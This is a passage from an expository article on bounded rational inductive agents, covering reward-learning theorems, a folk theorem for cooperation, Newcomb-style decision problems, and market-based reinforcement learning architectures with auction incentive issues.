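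A second theorem, for pseudorandom rewards, replaces the guaranteed minimum L_t with an efficiently computable mean μ_t. A BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of μ_t. The rewards must look random to any procedure with as much computing time as the agent, not just to the hypotheses. An agent that could predict the digits of π might test the ticket only when the digit was 0, and the record would then make the ticket look worthless.

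The theorem requires only a fairly weak form of randomness, in which no such procedure can select in advance a set of rounds whose average reward differs from the mean. A similar result holds for independent, truly random rewards. A BRIA therefore learns to prefer a sure 30 cents to a ticket that pays a dollar if a remote decimal digit of π is a 7, as an agent with a logical inductor does. The BRIA learns this from rewards, without assigning a probability to any claim about the digit.

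### How two BRIAs can cooperate

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. If a mixture of joint moves gives both players more than each could guarantee with a single fixed move, then for any two lists of hypotheses, there are BRIAs that cover those lists and play as close to the mixture as we like in the long run. Conversely, if the lists include the simplest hypotheses, each BRIA averages at least what it could guarantee with a fixed move.

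In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the other gets nothing. A player can guarantee $1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation qualifies. The proof constructs two BRIAs that always estimate a reward of $2 and cooperate in, for example, 90% of rounds. In the other rounds, one player tests a move while the other defects.

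A hypothesis that promises $3.90 for defecting is right about most rounds, but the agent tests it only when the opponent also defects. Each test earns $1 instead of the promised $3.90, so the hypothesis's record tends to minus infinity. If the players split the test rounds evenly between themselves and between the two moves, each player averages $2.85, so neither overestimates.

Folk theorems about repeated games usually rely on players cooperating to avoid later punishment. A BRIA ignores later rounds, so cooperation here depends entirely on when the tests take place. Both players have to schedule them together, in a way that the hypotheses can't predict. The theorem doesn't show that two agents each running the auction would start to cooperate.

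The theorem also allows much less attractive outcomes. Two BRIAs can defect together in 99% of rounds, or settle on a pattern that averages $1.20 for one and $3.60 for the other. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether the frequencies of a BRIA's moves converge to Nash or correlated equilibria. Their theorem shows that some don't, because it allows other outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium of either type. A positive answer would therefore need further conditions.

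### The same three problems without prices

We can apply the theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues to Garrabrant's three problems, although they don't analyse these problems themselves. The five-and-ten problem is the easiest. Taking the $10 always brings a reward of 1, so by the theorem on guaranteed rewards a BRIA takes it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A rich hypothesis in the auction can't bet against an option, as the rich trader does with its void bets. It can only outbid the other hypotheses, and it then has to pay what it promised. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum comment based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, credits the auction with solving the problem of untaken actions.

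The solution keeps one drawback of exploration, because an agent whose estimates stay below 1 also has to test a hypothesis that promises 1 for a disastrous action. The auction makes these tests increasingly rare but never ends them, and a single disaster has no effect on a long-run average.

A BRIA has no market, so the problem with an equally strong predictor requires a separate logical inductor to forecast the BRIA's choice. Let p be the price the inductor gives to "the agent takes the $5", and suppose the BRIA's hypotheses can look up p, as Garrabrant's agent can. One hypothesis can recommend the $10 and promise (10 + 100p)/1000, which is exactly what taking the $10 pays. The BRIA must average at least that much, and taking the $5 always pays 0.005 less, so it takes the $10 in nearly every round. It earns about 0.010 per round, no better than an inductor-based agent that explores.

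This failure doesn't occur in every version of Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs learn to take only the closed box, which follows if the choice reliably brings the large reward. They also use Newcomb's problem to criticise minimising regret, the usual goal in theories of learning from repeated choices. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward the best option would have given.

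In their example, p is the probability that the agent takes one box. One box pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and taking both pays 0.25p more. An agent that always takes one box gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while an agent that always takes both gets 0.25 with a regret of 0.

In the hidden-bit problem, taking the $10 always pays at least 0.010, so a BRIA is guaranteed to average at least that much. The criterion also allows an average close to 0.0575, the highest available. We can build such an agent using the folk theorem's method. On most days it takes the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if the bit is 1, and it always estimates 0.05. On rare test days it plans to take the $10 if the bit is 0. The predictor foresees this and pays no bonus, so no promise above 0.05 yields more than 0.010. This works only if the hypotheses can't predict which days are test days.

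The auction would probably not find this policy. A hypothesis that recommends it loses money when the bit is 0, because it must outbid a rival that promises 0.010 for the $10 and it gets back only 0.005. It could make up the loss when the bit is 1, but another hypothesis can bid on those days alone, promise slightly more and take the profit.

### What the theory gives up

A BRIA makes no estimate bearing on Goldbach's conjecture unless the reward for some option depends on it. A logical inductor assigns a price to every sentence, and its prices for related sentences become coherent over time even if no decision ever depends on them. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion for BRIAs could guarantee similar coherence. They also conjecture that one could build a BRIA by combining a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom exploration.

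Even a BRIA's estimates of its own rewards aren't reliable as beliefs. The criterion forbids lasting overestimation but allows the agent to underestimate forever, as the two cooperating BRIAs do when they estimate $2 but receive $2.85 on average. Like the theorems about logical inductors, all these guarantees hold only in the limit.

### Deciding what to think about

Garrabrant and colleagues left open how a reasoner could direct its thinking to what matters for a choice. They trace this demand to the statistician L. J. Savage, who in 1967 wanted probability theory to account for the time and effort that thinking takes. Their algorithm can't be directed to concentrate on particular sentences, such as those related to Goldbach's conjecture. They suggest, as pure speculation, that another program might use a partly trained inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related, and sometimes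 decide that training the inductor further is the best use of its time.

A BRIA does part of what they wanted, because it uses its computing power only on rules for the choices it faces. But the auction runs every active hypothesis in every round, however easy the choice, and doesn't charge any of them for the time. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can show how best to use a fixed amount of computing, such as ten hours, on any given problem. They contrast their approach with computer scientist Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that meets given computational limits. Such programs are hard to design in general, while the auction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate.

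We could try to make thinking one of the agent's options. Suppose a guess earns a reward of 0.6, while a calculation leads to an answer worth 1 but uses computing time worth 0.3. If the agent can calculate and answer within one round, the net reward is 0.7, and a BRIA learns to calculate. But if the calculation takes up the current round and the reward comes only in the next, a BRIA guesses, because it considers only the current round's reward.

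*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a market that can pay for such intermediate steps in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards over a series of actions. In their "deep market", many simple sub-agents bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner of that right, acts, collects any reward, and later receives the next winner's bid.

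For example, a sub-agent might buy the right to act for 0.3, write an intermediate result into shared memory, and sell the right for 0.5 to another sub-agent, which uses the result to give an answer worth 0.7. Each gains 0.2, although only the second action brought a reward. The number of steps can vary with the problem, whereas a standard neural network uses a fixed number for each answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh consider this flexibility a major advantage, and they propose markets of language models in which each bidder adds a step to a chain of reasoning.

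They also introduce a wide market, which divides the state of the world into separate goods so that sub-agents can work on different parts in parallel. Each sub-agent then only has to value the goods it uses. The market needs a method for finding prices at which supply equals demand. They assume that such a method exists, although finding these prices is often intractable.

Neither market charges for computing time. In the deep market, every sub-agent must compute a bid at every step. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest an optional rent to stop owners from holding out for a better price, but it is a fixed share of the owner's wealth and doesn't depend on how much the owner computes.

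Multi-step plans also create problems for auctions. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers a version of a BRIA in which a bidder can buy a whole sequence of actions, so that nobody can outbid it halfway through. If the owner may refuse to sell, a bidder that starts rich can buy long sequences cheaply and use the income to keep others out.

A different problem arises if the owner must sell to any higher bidder. Suppose an action pays 15 or 5 on the third day, depending on a coin toss on the second, so it is worth 10 on average. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the contract. But if a "hyena" buys it for 11 after heads and makes no offer after tails, the first bidder averages only (11 + 5)/2 = 8. The first bidder should then pay no more than 8, and an action worth 9 might win instead.

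The sensible bidder could protect itself by setting a different price for each result of the toss, but it would then have to track details that its plan doesn't otherwise need. Competition among hyenas would also help. If several of them know that the contract is worth 15 after heads, they should push its price close to 15, and the first bidder again averages about 10. This matches Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's observation that sub-agents have an incentive to bid the true value of acting once the market is in equilibrium. They don't prove that training leads to such an equilibrium, and they leave the conditions for convergence to future work, along with a counterpart to the BRIA's guarantee that every hypothesis gets a fair test.
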